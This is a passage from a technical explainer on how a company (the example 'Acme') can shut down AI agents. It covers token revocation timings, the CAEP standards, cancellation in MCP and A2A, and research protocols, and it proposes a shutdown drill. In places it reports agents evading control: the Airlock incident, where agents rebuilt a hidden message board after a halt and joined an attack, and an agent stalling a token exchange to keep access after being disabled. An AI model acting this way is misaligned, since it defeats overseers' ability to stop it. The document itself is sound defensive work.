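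The 33 resources that supported CAE cover more of a company's daily work than their share suggests, because they include Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Microsoft Graph, the shared interface to much of Microsoft 365. Azure DevOps and the Power BI service also supported CAE. But there was no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, in Azure Storage, or in Azure Resource Manager, which controls a company's cloud servers. An agent with administrative access to the cloud could do far more damage through these services than in a Teams channel.

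ERNW also timed revocation at the four best-known services, measuring each combination of service and event three times. It sent a request every ten seconds until the service refused one.

| Service or event | Time until the service refused the token |
|---|---|
| SharePoint and Teams, most events | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Exchange | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft Graph | A few seconds to several minutes for the same event |
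| High user risk | Often 2 to 5 minutes, even at the faster services |
| Request from a forbidden network location | Immediate in every measurement |

Three measurements are too few to establish a typical or maximum time, and Microsoft allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. The immediate result for network locations is easier to trust because the service already has a copy of the location rule and checks the address of each request against it, without waiting for a message from Entra.

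Even where a service supports CAE, the client must also request a covered token for Entra to issue one, and ERNW saw Microsoft's own programs regularly request ordinary tokens instead. An attacker with a stolen refresh token can also request ordinary tokens, unless a separate protection ties the refresh token to the employee's device. However, in earlier tests on Microsoft Graph, the researcher Fabian Bader found that disabling or deleting an account sometimes invalidated ordinary tokens early too.

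Microsoft justifies 28-hour tokens by saying that events now end access when necessary. But if an attacker steals one of these tokens and nobody notices, no event ends its access, and it can work for more than a day instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Only 7 of the 33 resources in ERNW's sample issued the longer tokens. A company can bring the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting any value for how often users must sign in.

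### Agents with their own identity

ERNW's tests concerned users, so they apply best to agents that act on someone's behalf. When software uses its own identity, CAE supports only requests sent to Microsoft Graph, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. An agent that reads mail through Graph may lose access within minutes after an administrator disables it, but an agent that calls another Microsoft service directly keeps access until its token expires.

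For software, Entra sends a revocation when an administrator disables or deletes the service principal, or when Microsoft's monitoring rates it as high-risk. An administrator can also manually mark it as compromised. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals*, an article by Office 365 IT Pros, describes this as a way to revoke its access through CAE. Again, Acme can withdraw a token early only if the developer wrote the agent to request tokens that CAE covers.

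CAE doesn't support managed identities, which Acme might choose because they leave no stored secret to steal. If an agent that works directly under a managed identity misbehaves, Acme can't use CAE to revoke the token it already has.

It is also unclear whether the newer agent identities qualify for CAE. Microsoft's documentation covers service principals for a company's own applications. Entra's audit log records a new agent identity as a service principal, but that doesn't mean CAE treats the two alike. Acme can find out before an emergency by checking Entra's sign-in logs, which show whether Entra issued a CAE token, and by disabling a test agent in the middle of a task to see how long it keeps its access.

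### Sending a revocation to another vendor

Acme's chat service comes from an outside vendor, and Microsoft gives other vendors no public way to join its CAE. Microsoft offers a partial substitute, Global Secure Access, which routes a company's traffic through Microsoft's network. CAE can protect the token the employee needs to reach that network, but this helps only with applications she reaches through it.

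Two open standards do the same job between vendors. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one vendor sends security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as a revoked session. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets out the minimum features two products need to work together. If Acme's identity provider and chat vendor both followed this draft, a revocation would go like this:

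1. The chat vendor, as the receiver, authenticates to the identity provider, which is the transmitter. It creates a stream, which is a standing subscription to events.
2. The chat vendor can request a test event to check that the stream works.
3. An Acme administrator ends a session. The identity provider prepares a signed message containing one event, in this case *session-revoked*, with an identifier for the user and a reason.
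4. The identity provider pushes the message to the chat vendor or holds it until the vendor next asks for new messages.
5. The chat vendor verifies the signature, finds the matching account and ends the session.

Delivery can account for much of *S*. If the chat vendor checks for messages every five minutes, it may not receive a revocation for almost five minutes. The draft allows either delivery method and sets no deadline for acting on an event.

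A vendor can also comply with the draft without supporting revocation. The draft describes three uses (revoked sessions, changed credentials, and changes in whether a device meets company policy), and a product needs to support only one. For example, a chat service would comply if it reacted only when a laptop stopped meeting company policy. Acme should ask whether its vendor supports *session-revoked*, and whether the vendor responds by revoking an agent's tokens or only by signing the user out of the website.

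An event also has to identify whose access is ending, which is harder with agents. The draft requires support for two identifier formats, an email address and an issuer paired with a user identifier. If Acme's agent acts for an employee, either format would most naturally identify the employee. The chat vendor might then sign her out without learning that the agent was the problem. To stop only the agent, both vendors would need to agree on how to identify it. Parecki's proposed Global Token Revocation doesn't solve this, because it also revokes all of a user's tokens.

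#### Who sends and who receives

Few products have shown publicly that they can both transmit and receive signals. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports a test of eight implementations from seven companies at a conference in October 2025. Okta's product and one from SGNL passed as both transmitters and receivers. Google passed as a transmitter, as did Jamf and Omnissa, which make software for managing company devices.

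The participants mostly sell identity and device management software, which makes sense for a first test because those products detect the events. But a revocation withdraws an agent's access only when the application that holds the data receives it and acts on it. Google runs email and chat services, but it passed only as a sender. So Acme has good reason to believe its identity provider could send a revocation, but very little reason to believe its ticket tool would respond.

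Shared Signals and CAEP became final standards in 2025, but the profile for making products work together is still a draft. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes all three, opened a 60-day public review of the draft on 27 July 2026. On 12 September, the working group's leaders confirmed that reviewers' feedback required several updates. Three days later, the group agreed to revise the draft and restart the process, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), which doesn't specify the updates.

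The new timetable begins with a 15-day review by the working group and another 60-day public review. If a 14-day vote follows, as in the original schedule, the profile needs at least 89 days after the revision is ready. It therefore can't become final before mid-December 2026, and will probably take longer. Vendors can still build to the finished standards, but they have to settle more of the details with each other.

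### From 24 hours to ten minutes

Without a signal, the agent's access ends only when its credentials expire. Under Cross App Access, the agent may hold both an access token and an ID-JAG that it hasn't exchanged yet. In an example by Parecki and colleagues, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours.

Suppose Acme's identity provider issues an ID-JAG at 9:00 on Monday and an administrator disables the agent a moment later. The agent waits until just before 9:05 and exchanges the ID-JAG at the chat vendor's authorization server. The signature is genuine and the ID-JAG hasn't expired, so the vendor issues a 24-hour token. The agent loses access at about 9:05 on Tuesday.

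*300 + 86,400 = 86,700 seconds, or 24 hours and 5 minutes*

In the worst case, an agent that acts once every two seconds could complete 43,350 actions in that time. If the agent exchanges each ID-JAG immediately and the cut comes at a random point in the life of its 24-hour token, it keeps access for about 12 hours on average, enough for 21,600 actions. These lifetimes are illustrative, and a vendor may choose very different ones.

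| Lifetime of the access token | Longest access after the cut, with a five-minute ID-JAG | Actions at one every two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours 5 minutes | 43,350 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes | 1,950 |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 300 |

These figures apply only if the vendor follows the advice not to issue a refresh token. If it issued one, the delay would have no fixed limit. The figures also leave out work the agent has already queued, which may run after its access ends.

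If Acme can't shorten the token's lifetime, it can limit the number of actions the agent takes. Nirmata (2026) sells a product that carries out the ID-JAG exchange for agents and applies policies and budgets to each call. A limit of 100 calls an hour would hold the agent to about 2,400 actions in the worst case, instead of 43,350. That is still enough to leak a channel's messages, so the limit works better against bulk copying or deletion than against a few well-chosen requests.

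#### The test by AWS and Okta

In November 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published a test with much shorter token lifetimes on its machine learning blog. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the post, gives the main results. The testers registered an agent in Okta, assigned a user to it, and then removed the assignment. Okta refused new requests within about one second, and the tokens it had already approved expired in less than five minutes.

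Each time the agent requested access for the user, Okta checked that the agent was active, that the user was assigned to it, and that an administrator had connected the agent to the target authorization server. If all three checks passed, Okta issued an ID-JAG that worked once and expired in five minutes. AWS's software exchanged the ID-JAG for an access token that also lasted five minutes.

By the arithmetic above, an agent that held on to its ID-JAG could have kept access for almost ten minutes. AWS's software handles the exchange, so an agent has little chance to delay it. The extra steps added about 0.6 seconds, or 2%, to a request that took around 30 seconds. Speed is therefore a weak argument for 24-hour tokens, although a company that uses five-minute tokens depends more on its identity provider staying available.

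The test shows what is possible when the companies involved agree on short token lifetimes. The agent and the two MCP servers it used all ran on AWS. Acme's chat vendor might choose a 24-hour lifetime, in which case Okta could refuse new requests just as quickly, but the old token could work until the next day. The test also measured time from when the administrator made the change, so the results don't include *D* or *C*.

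### Who could revoke the Drift tokens

Most of the delay in stopping one of the largest token thefts on record came from detecting it. Salesloft, a sales software company, ran a chatbot called Drift, which hundreds of companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. Attackers stole the OAuth tokens that Salesloft held for these connections and, according to Google's threat researchers, used them to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025.

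On 20 August, twelve days after the first exports, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Limiting access tokens to five minutes would have made little difference on its own, because the attackers also had refresh tokens and could get new access tokens whenever they needed them.

A customer could have disconnected Drift from its own Salesforce account, but it first had to learn of the theft. Salesforce could revoke the tokens for every customer at once because its authorization server had issued them, but the customers' identity providers could not. Disabling an employee's sign-in wouldn't necessarily have revoked a token that Salesloft held, and the attackers didn't need to sign in as that employee.

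Okta reported that the attackers tried to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed, because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. The token was still valid, so the block didn't depend on anyone detecting the theft or revoking the token. Acme could ask its chat vendor for the same restriction, which would protect it from a thief who uses a stolen token on another machine. The restriction wouldn't have helped in the refunds attack, because those requests came from Acme's own agent at its usual address.

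## Checking that the agent's work has stopped

An agent can still cause harm after its last token expires, because other systems may hold work it started. A resource server checks the token when a request arrives. If the request schedules a job for later, the server may run the job without checking the token again.

Suppose an Acme administrator cuts off the fault-reporting agent at 9:35. Any of these could still put a ticket in front of a customer:

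- a message in a queue, waiting for the second agent that writes Acme's tickets
- a job that the agent scheduled yesterday for 10:00 today
- a token that the ticket-writing agent obtained through token exchange before the cut
- a report that the agent handed to another company's translation agent
- a bulk import of 50 tickets that the ticket tool accepted at 9:34 and is still processing

Stopping the agents themselves may not be enough. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests turned a shared software repository into a message board. The agents legitimately held credentials for the repository. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about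 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The halt stopped the running agents, but evidently new ones could still write to the repository.

### Cancellation is a request

MCP's July 2026 specification includes a Tasks extension, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a standard way to handle long-running work. The extension lets a server answer a tool call with a task identifier instead of a result. The agent then checks back for the result and can ask the server to cancel the task. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge the cancellation but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working afterwards and may finish normally.

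The specification also lets the agent's software delete its records of a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. In an emergency, Acme needs the task identifier in those records to check the server for how the task ended. It should check soon, since the server may discard its own record after a set time.

Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, handles cancellation similarly. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, the manual page for one vendor's A2A command, describes cancellation as cooperative and warns that the agent may already have finished. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling A2A tasks, tells developers to expect no more updates if the agent supports cancellation. But Acme would also receive no updates from an agent that had lost its connection and was still working, so their absence doesn't prove that the agent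 has stopped. Neither protocol could easily guarantee more, since a server may have sent the email by the time the cancellation arrives.

Frameworks for building agents have similar gaps. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six of them, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The test programs contained no AI model, so any failure came from the framework, and each program logged when an action took effect. None of the six gave all the guarantees that an operator would reasonably assume. A tool running on its own thread could still act after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, and some actions took effect after a reported timeout.

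Approval steps also failed to stop some actions. In all five frameworks that can ask a person before an action, the request paused only one branch of the work, so a parallel action could go ahead before the person answered. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. It didn't happen in more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time.

Khan fixed these failures with a gate, outside the framework, that blocks any action from a cancelled run. The gate added about a millisecond to each change. Like a gateway, it works only if every action has to pass through it.

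### A late ticket after a successful shutdown

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which every check on a shutdown succeeds and the work continues anyway. At Acme, it might go like this:

1. At 9:33, the fault-reporting agent, which works for customer support, reserves ticket 812. The ticket tool holds it as a draft.
2. At 9:34, the agent puts a message in a queue telling the ticket-writing agent to publish the draft.
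3. At 9:35, the administrator cancels the fault-reporting agent's task, and the server acknowledges.
4. At 9:36, the administrator revokes the agent's token, and the authorization server confirms.
5. At 9:37, the agent's process exits.
6. At 9:40, the ticket-writing agent takes the message from the queue and publishes ticket 812 with its own valid credential.

All three confirmations were accurate. The server had received the cancellation, the token no longer worked, and the process had ended. But none of them covered the message in the queue or the draft in the ticket tool.

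Suppose the sales team also uses the ticket-writing agent, under a separate grant of authority. The agent should then keep running but refuse jobs that depend on support's withdrawn grant. If Acme instead cut off everything downstream, including this agent, sales would lose its tickets even though nobody had withdrawn the sales team's permission. Leaving the agent alone could let support's old job go through under that permission.

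Zhan and colleagues measured the effects of blocking too little and blocking too much in a smart-home service. A planning agent gave an assistant a corrupted schedule, which the assistant used to control a lamp. A separate agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. When the alert came after the assistant had started using the schedule, blocking the schedule at its source still let through an average of 13 faulty lamp commands. Blocking every device stopped the lamp commands, but it also stopped all ten of the separate agent's legitimate commands. Airlock, which records what each agent has read, stopped every faulty lamp command after the alert and allowed all ten legitimate commands.

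The first faulty command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alert, and 99% of stop commands to the busiest machine took 2.3 seconds or less. Software could therefore intervene before the lamp changed, but an administrator who first had to consult a sponsor could not.

### Retiring a grant instead of an agent

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that withdraws a specific grant of authority without removing the agents. Every grant has a version number, and every job records the grant and version that authorised it.

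1. **Retire the grant.** Acme's central record marks version 1 of support's grant as retired. Nobody can issue or delegate new authority under it. The same step fixes the list of systems that must report back and the list of messages already sent under the grant. It doesn't yet affect jobs that a vendor is holding.
2. **Set a fence at each vendor.** The ticket tool and every other listed system start to refuse operations that rely on version 1. Each vendor's own log determines whether an operation came before or after its fence, so different vendors' clocks don't have to agree. The vendor issues a receipt for each relevant operation that it accepted earlier.
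3. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message has a unique identifier and must end as accepted, refused or expired. Without this step, the queue could truthfully report that it was empty just after passing on a job, and the ticket tool could truthfully report no pending work just before receiving it.
4. **Combine the reports.** The result is "stopped" if every system has a fence and has accounted for its jobs and messages. It is "not stopped" if there is evidence of live work, and "unknown" if evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer never turns "unknown" into "stopped" by itself.

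To handle shared agents, each job lists the smallest sets of grants that would be enough to authorise it. Compare two jobs:

*Σ₁ = {{support}, {sales}}*

*Σ₂ = {{support, sales}}*

Either grant is enough for the first job. If it was running on support's grant, it can continue after Acme retires that grant, but only if the operation stays exactly the same and the system rechecks the job and records the sales grant as its new basis in a single step. The second job needs both grants, so it ends when Acme retires either one. Ticket 812 depends on support's grant alone, so the ticket tool won't publish it.

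Here, "stopped" means only that the retired grant can't authorise anything new at the listed systems. Tickets published before the fence took effect stay published, and Acme would have to correct them separately. The ticket-writing agent also keeps working for sales.

If a vendor can neither list its pending jobs nor refuse them, the result will remain unknown, because Acme would see the same evidence whether or not a delayed job was waiting. Zhu and Wang prove this in their formal model, so better monitoring by Acme can't solve the problem. The vendor has to provide more information or a way to block the job.

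### Seventeen tests without a live vendor

Zhu and Wang tested a software version of the protocol on 17 cases. In the central comparison, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the action.

| What happened before the attempt | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation, with the grant retired but no fence | 1 of 1 |
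| Cancellation, with the grant retired and a fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded its data before the grant was retired. All 17 outcomes matched the expected ones, and a separately written checker confirmed them all. The checker also rejected all 44 altered traces, which are records of a test run with some facts changed. The checksums in these traces had been recalculated, so the checker had to detect that the events themselves broke the rules.

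The comparison is good evidence that the fence stops a late action, because the worker did the same thing each time. It is much weaker evidence about whether Acme's vendors could run the protocol. No live vendor took part, the actions were harmless records in a local system, and names such as MCP and A2A stood for types of system, not real services. The team that ran the comparison also designed the protocol and wrote the expected outcomes.

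The formal guarantee holds only if someone has registered every system and route through which the grant can act, so it depends on the inventory that most companies don't have. If Acme's developer had obtained the forgotten API key under support's grant and nobody had listed it, the protocol could report "stopped" while the key was still being used to create tickets.

### Withdrawing a single delegation

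Acme may want to withdraw one delegation and leave the rest of a grant alone. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out exactly which agents should lose their authority when that happens. They treat delegations as links in a graph *G* that begins at trusted sources. If *reach(G)* is the set of agents that have an unbroken path from a source, withdrawing the link *e* should cut off these agents:

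*reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})*

These are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. Suppose support and sales both delegate to the ticket-writing agent, which delegates to the translation agent. If Acme withdraws support's link to the ticket-writing agent, the ticket-writing and translation agents keep their authority because the path from sales remains. If support had been the only one delegating to the ticket-writing agent, both would lose their authority, even though the translation agent belongs to another company.

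Software that withdraws several links at once needs to calculate their combined effect. If Acme withdraws the support and sales links together but its software calculates each effect separately, each calculation counts the other path as intact and nobody loses access. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on random graphs and found that in about 21% of batches, it left some agents with authority they should have lost.

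A more realistic test used 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, each run 20 times, which produced 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegations. The test then simulated 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single link.

| Method | Shared agents with another valid source that kept their access | Withdrawals handled exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 320 of 320 | 100% |
| Cut off everything downstream | 0 of 320 | 35.7% |
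| Cut off only agents in one organisation's domain | Not reported | 49.0% |

VERA's perfect score is expected, because its own rule defines the right answer. The other methods' scores are more informative. The third method missed agents all 880 times that the withdrawal should have affected another organisation. The 500 traces come from only 25 distinct cases, 13 of which had a shared agent, and the workloads were artificial, so the results can't show how often real companies would face the problem.

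VERA's rule also requires only one valid source, so it doesn't suit a job that needs two approvals. It relies on other systems to deliver revocations, so withdrawing support's link wouldn't remove the message about ticket 812 from the queue.

### Whether agents can keep track themselves

An agent that kept track of its own permissions could decline a job it was no longer authorized to do. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this, using pairs of invented histories. In both histories of a pair, an agent is initially allowed to export some data. In one, its permission depends entirely on a grant to its manager. In the other, the company has also granted it permission directly. The company then revokes the manager's grant, so the right answer is to deny the export in the first history and allow it in the second. A model gets credit only if it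 answers both correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero.

| What the model received | Models | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary of events | Four open-weight models | 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 |
| Summary and a trusted allow-or-deny decision | The same four | 16, 16, 16 and 15 of 16 |
| Short summary of events | GPT-5.6 | 0 of 32 |
| Full history | GPT-5.6 | 30 of 32 |
| Notes the model had kept itself | Qwen and Gemma | 57 and 61 of 96 |
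| Exact record of grants | Qwen and Gemma | 94 and 88 of 96 |

The summaries of the two histories were identical, so no model could have told the histories apart, and GPT-5.6's zero isn't evidence of poor reasoning. The results for the models' own notes are more worrying, because the models had enough space to keep an exact record. Qwen's notes often led to wrong answers when software replayed them. Gemma sometimes kept adequate notes but still answered incorrectly.

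Knowing who has access today isn't enough to determine who will still have it after a revocation. For *N* agents, Choi and colleagues prove that at least *2^(N(N−1)/2)* different sets of grants can produce the same current access but different access after some later change. For ten agents, that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. But a table of every possible direct grant to those ten agents, from the company or from one another, has only 100 yes-or-no entries. Ordinary software can store that table exactly, so Acme has little reason to rely on an agent's memory.

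A last experiment compared an advisory authorization check with one that could block actions. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each set of 128 test episodes. All eight went through when the check was advisory, and none did when it could block them. The blocking check prevented the effects without improving the model's judgment. These were synthetic cases with a few models, and newer models may do better. Even so, Acme shouldn't treat an agent's statement that it has stopped as evidence that it has.

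### A shutdown drill for Acme

Acme can run the drill with a test agent, a test chat channel and a test project in the ticket tool. Before the cut, the test agent starts every kind of work that might continue after the cut and labels each item so staff can find it in the vendors' logs. The sales team also sends one ordinary job through the ticket-writing agent.

The administrator should run the drill twice. In the first run, they use only the identity provider's kill switch, to see what survives it. In the second, they add the other cuts in the table.

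| System | What to start | What to cut | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | Reading the test channel every ten seconds | The agent's grant at the vendor | Time of the last successful read; refusal of a saved token |
| Ticket tool | A slow import of 50 tickets | The import and the API key | Tickets created after the cut; final status of the import; refusal of the saved key |
| Queue | Ten messages for the ticket-writing agent | The test agent's messages | What happened to each of the ten |
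| Scheduler | A job due in 30 minutes | The job and anything that could recreate it | Whether anything runs when the job is due |
| MCP server | A task that takes 20 minutes | The task, keeping its identifier | Final status and any effects |
| Ticket-writing agent | A token derived from the test agent's access | The delegation from the test agent | Refusal of the derived token; arrival of the sales ticket |

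For each system, Acme measures how long the effects continued:

*stopping time = time of the last labelled effect − time of the cut*

Staff have to keep watching until after the scheduled job is due and the longest-lived token has expired, which could take a day. They should also try to restart the work, for example by presenting a saved token or resending an old queue message. A refusal in the vendor's log is better evidence that the work has stopped than a period without activity. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends that evaluations examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what the agent was seen to do.

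Acme has to decide in advance how to treat the import that the ticket tool accepted before the cut. Under Khan's rule, no effect may occur after the operator has seen confirmation of the stop, so a ticket that appears later is a failure. Zhu and Wang would let an operation finish if the vendor had irrevocably accepted it before the fence and could produce a receipt. Acme should use Khan's stricter rule for anything a customer can see. For internal tickets, it could accept a complete list of what the import will still create.

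A system passes if its labelled effects end within the time limit Acme set beforehand, every item has a known outcome, and the saved credentials fail. The drill passes only if every system passes and the sales ticket arrives. One late ticket makes the result "not stopped". If the ticket vendor can't say what happened to the import, its result is "unknown", which isn't a pass. Acme could then have its agents put tickets in its own queue and send them to the vendor one at a time, so that most of the unfinished work stays where Acme can delete it.

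## When the identity provider fails or is broken into

Acme's shutdown drill assumes that the identity provider is running and that the people giving it instructions work for Acme. An outage breaks the first assumption, and a break-in can break the second. Acme has to prepare for the two separately, because what helps with one tends to make the other worse. Long-lived tokens and spare administrator accounts keep a company working through an outage, but an intruder can use them too. Short-lived tokens and frequent replacement of signing keys limit an intruder, but add more possible points of failure in normal operation.

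Microsoft has had both an outage and a break-in involving the same set of signing keys. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major security incidents, reported in 2024 that Microsoft had stopped replacing the keys in 2021 after the manual process caused a major outage. In 2023, attackers used an old key from that set to read government email.

### How long agents keep working without new tokens

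When a provider stops issuing tokens, agents fail one by one as their access tokens expire. Suppose each agent renews only at expiry, and renewals fall evenly across the day. If tokens last *L* and the outage lasts *T*, the average agent loses this much working time:

*T − L/2*, if the outage lasts at least as long as a token

*T²/(2L)*, if the outage is shorter

| Token lifetime | Agents that stop during a three-hour outage | Average time lost per agent |
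|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | All, within 5 minutes | 2 hours 57 minutes |
| 1 hour | All, within an hour | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | One in eight | 11 minutes |

Five-minute tokens stop a rogue agent within five minutes, but they also stop every other agent that quickly whenever the provider fails. Day-long tokens let most agents keep working through a three-hour outage, but may also let a rogue one keep working until the next day.

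Renewing early eases the trade-off a little. If Acme's agents hold one-hour tokens but renew them every five minutes, each agent has at least 55 minutes left when an outage begins. A disabled agent can still keep access for at most an hour, but the average rises from 30 minutes to 57.5 because an agent nearly always holds a fresh token when it is disabled.

Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation is meant to avoid the choice by pairing long-lived tokens with a revocation signal. But the signal starts at the identity provider, so it may fail in the same outage. Many agents also won't hold these tokens. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) found them in sign-ins to only three Microsoft services over 30 days in the publication's own small tenant.

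Short-lived tokens also mean more work for the provider. A thousand agents with five-minute tokens make 288,000 renewals a day, compared with 1,000 for day-long tokens. After an outage, the agents all try to renew at once, so developers should have each one wait a random interval before it retries.

### Which outages reached sign-in

Headlines about cloud outages rarely show whether the identity provider could still issue tokens. In several recent outages it probably could, and agents would have failed for other reasons.

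Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a system that checks requests to Google's interfaces, according to a Google report quoted by Willison (2025). Google had earlier blamed its Identity and Access Management service, in a status line from that morning preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Workspot* (2025). On 29 May, Google had added a new quota check to Service Control without proper error handling. The faulty code didn't run until someone inserted a policy change on 12 June. According to ThousandEyes (2025), the components that check permissions then crashed on the empty policy data. Google's systems could not authorise any request, and its services could not authenticate to one another.

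An agent with a valid token would therefore have failed too, no matter how long the token lasted. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) repeats Google's preliminary figure of three hours for the outage, but all regions except one recovered in about two.

The failure also affected companies that had no contract with Google. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Cloudflare's Access authentication, which companies use to control who can open their applications, went down because it depended on Google's cloud. Acme should ask its identity provider which outside services it depends on to issue tokens.

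On 29 October 2025, a fault in Azure Front Door, the network that carries traffic to many of Microsoft's services, lasted from 15:45 UTC until just after midnight. Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage* (2025) lists Azure Active Directory B2C, which companies use to sign in their customers, among the affected services. For Entra, it lists mostly management functions. The outage clearly disrupted some sign-ins, but the list is weak evidence that Entra stopped issuing tokens to employees or agents.

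The outage of 31 August 2026 was more closely related to authentication. Inside IT's *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft-Diensten* (2026) reports that Outlook users could not log in and that Microsoft attributed the outage to a core authentication configuration shared by several services inside Exchange Online. An error message in Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) points to an expired certificate, though Microsoft had not confirmed this. Monitor's *Microsoftov težaven ponedeljek* (2026) adds that Microsoft first tried to reinstall the authentication components, but this failed on part of the infrastructure. Entra may have continued to issue valid tokens all evening, even though agents could not use them to access mail.

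In November 2026, Microsoft 365 failed for almost a day. Exchange Online was hit hardest, and most users could not reach their mailboxes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that Exchange Online uses, exposed by the combination of reduced capacity, redirected Teams traffic and the North American peak. The report's list of 14 affected services does not include Entra. But Pingoru's *CYPHER Learning* (2026) records that a software vendor complained of sporadic sign-in failures through Microsoft 365 that night. Some sign-ins evidently failed, but a general failure to issue tokens seems unlikely.

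A smaller incident is a better example of a sign-in failure. On 25 February 2025, Microsoft accidentally removed internet address records that one of Entra's automatic sign-in methods needed. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), the effects appeared gradually because other computers had stored the old records for up to five minutes. Microsoft had fixed about 94% of the impact within two hours, but the rest took until the next morning UTC. Agents with their own identities don't use that sign-in method, so they could probably have kept working, but an employee trying to start a new agent session might have been locked out.

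### Whether the kill switch works during an outage

An outage can block access to an identity provider's administration portal while administrators can still disable agents with a script. On 9 October 2025, some customers could not open the Entra administration portal, but programmatic management was unaffected, according to a Microsoft notice in Missouri S&T's *Azure services degraded* (2025). An administrator at Acme with a tested script could have disabled an agent that evening, but one who had only ever used the portal would have had to learn the commands first.

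A script is useless without the right permissions, and many companies let administrators hold powerful roles only temporarily, activating them through Entra Privileged Identity Management when needed. In December 2025, that service began returning errors after a configuration change. Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025) dates the first customer impact to 08:05 and the full incident response to 13:03. During those hours, an administrator might have been able to reach Entra but not to obtain the role needed to disable an agent.

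If the provider can't issue tokens, the switch hardly matters for agents with five-minute tokens, because they have already stopped. For an agent with a day-long token, the switch may have no effect until the provider recovers. After the recovery, the administrator should check that Entra saved the change. If it didn't, the rogue agent will get a new token when the other agents do.

A gateway that handles every request could block an agent while the provider is down, if it keeps its own list of blocked agents. But the gateway is another service that can fail. Windows Forum's *Microsoft 365 Outage in UK and Germany* (2026) reported that degraded infrastructure in Global Secure Access, Microsoft's gateway for network traffic, disrupted Outlook and Teams in Britain and Germany in October 2026.

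Outages also slow detection. Ticong (2026) warns in *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* that critical security alerts may not arrive when the mail service is down. Attackers exploit the confusion too. Within days of the November outage, Jasmin, Armer and Kale (2026), in *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures*, described mass emails that used it as a pretext to steal credentials. An employee who can't log in is more likely to believe a message asking her to sign in again. Acme should send its alerts through a second channel, such as text messages, and tell staff in advance where genuine outage notices will appear.

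### Failing open or closed

An application fails closed if it refuses requests when it can't check them, and fails open if it lets them through. Security staff usually prefer failing closed, but refusing a request can do more harm than allowing it. In *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, Okunytė (2026) reported that the November outage blocked chlorine alerts at a German theme park hotel and that 15 guests were injured. Nothing suggests that a refused token was the cause, but the case shows the danger of making a safety warning depend on an office system that may be down for a day.

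Acme should choose for each task, by comparing the harm from a missed action with the harm from an unauthorised one.

| Agent's task | During an outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning people of physical danger | Continue, through a local alarm that needs no sign-in | A missed warning can injure someone, while a false one wastes a few minutes |
| Reading product manuals | Continue for a few hours on earlier permissions | The manuals hold little that an intruder would want |
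| Filing internal tickets | Queue the tickets and check permission again before filing | A fault report can wait |
| Sending messages to customers | Stop | Nobody can recall a message once a customer has read it |
| Paying, deleting, creating accounts | Stop | Mistakes are expensive or permanent |

Failing open gives an attacker a reason to cause an outage or cut one application's connection to the provider. Acme should therefore limit the relaxed mode to named tasks and end it after a set time.

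Old permissions are also riskier than other old data. After the October 2025 outages, Microsoft changed Front Door so that its servers keep running on the last good configuration when an update fails. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) also describes a separate group of servers for critical Microsoft services that ran on a day-old configuration. Using an old configuration is sensible for directing web traffic, but a day-old list of permissions would readmit an agent that Acme disabled this morning. An application that keeps old permissions for emergencies needs a separate, current list of agents to refuse that it can read without contacting the provider.

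### The forged Microsoft tokens of 2023

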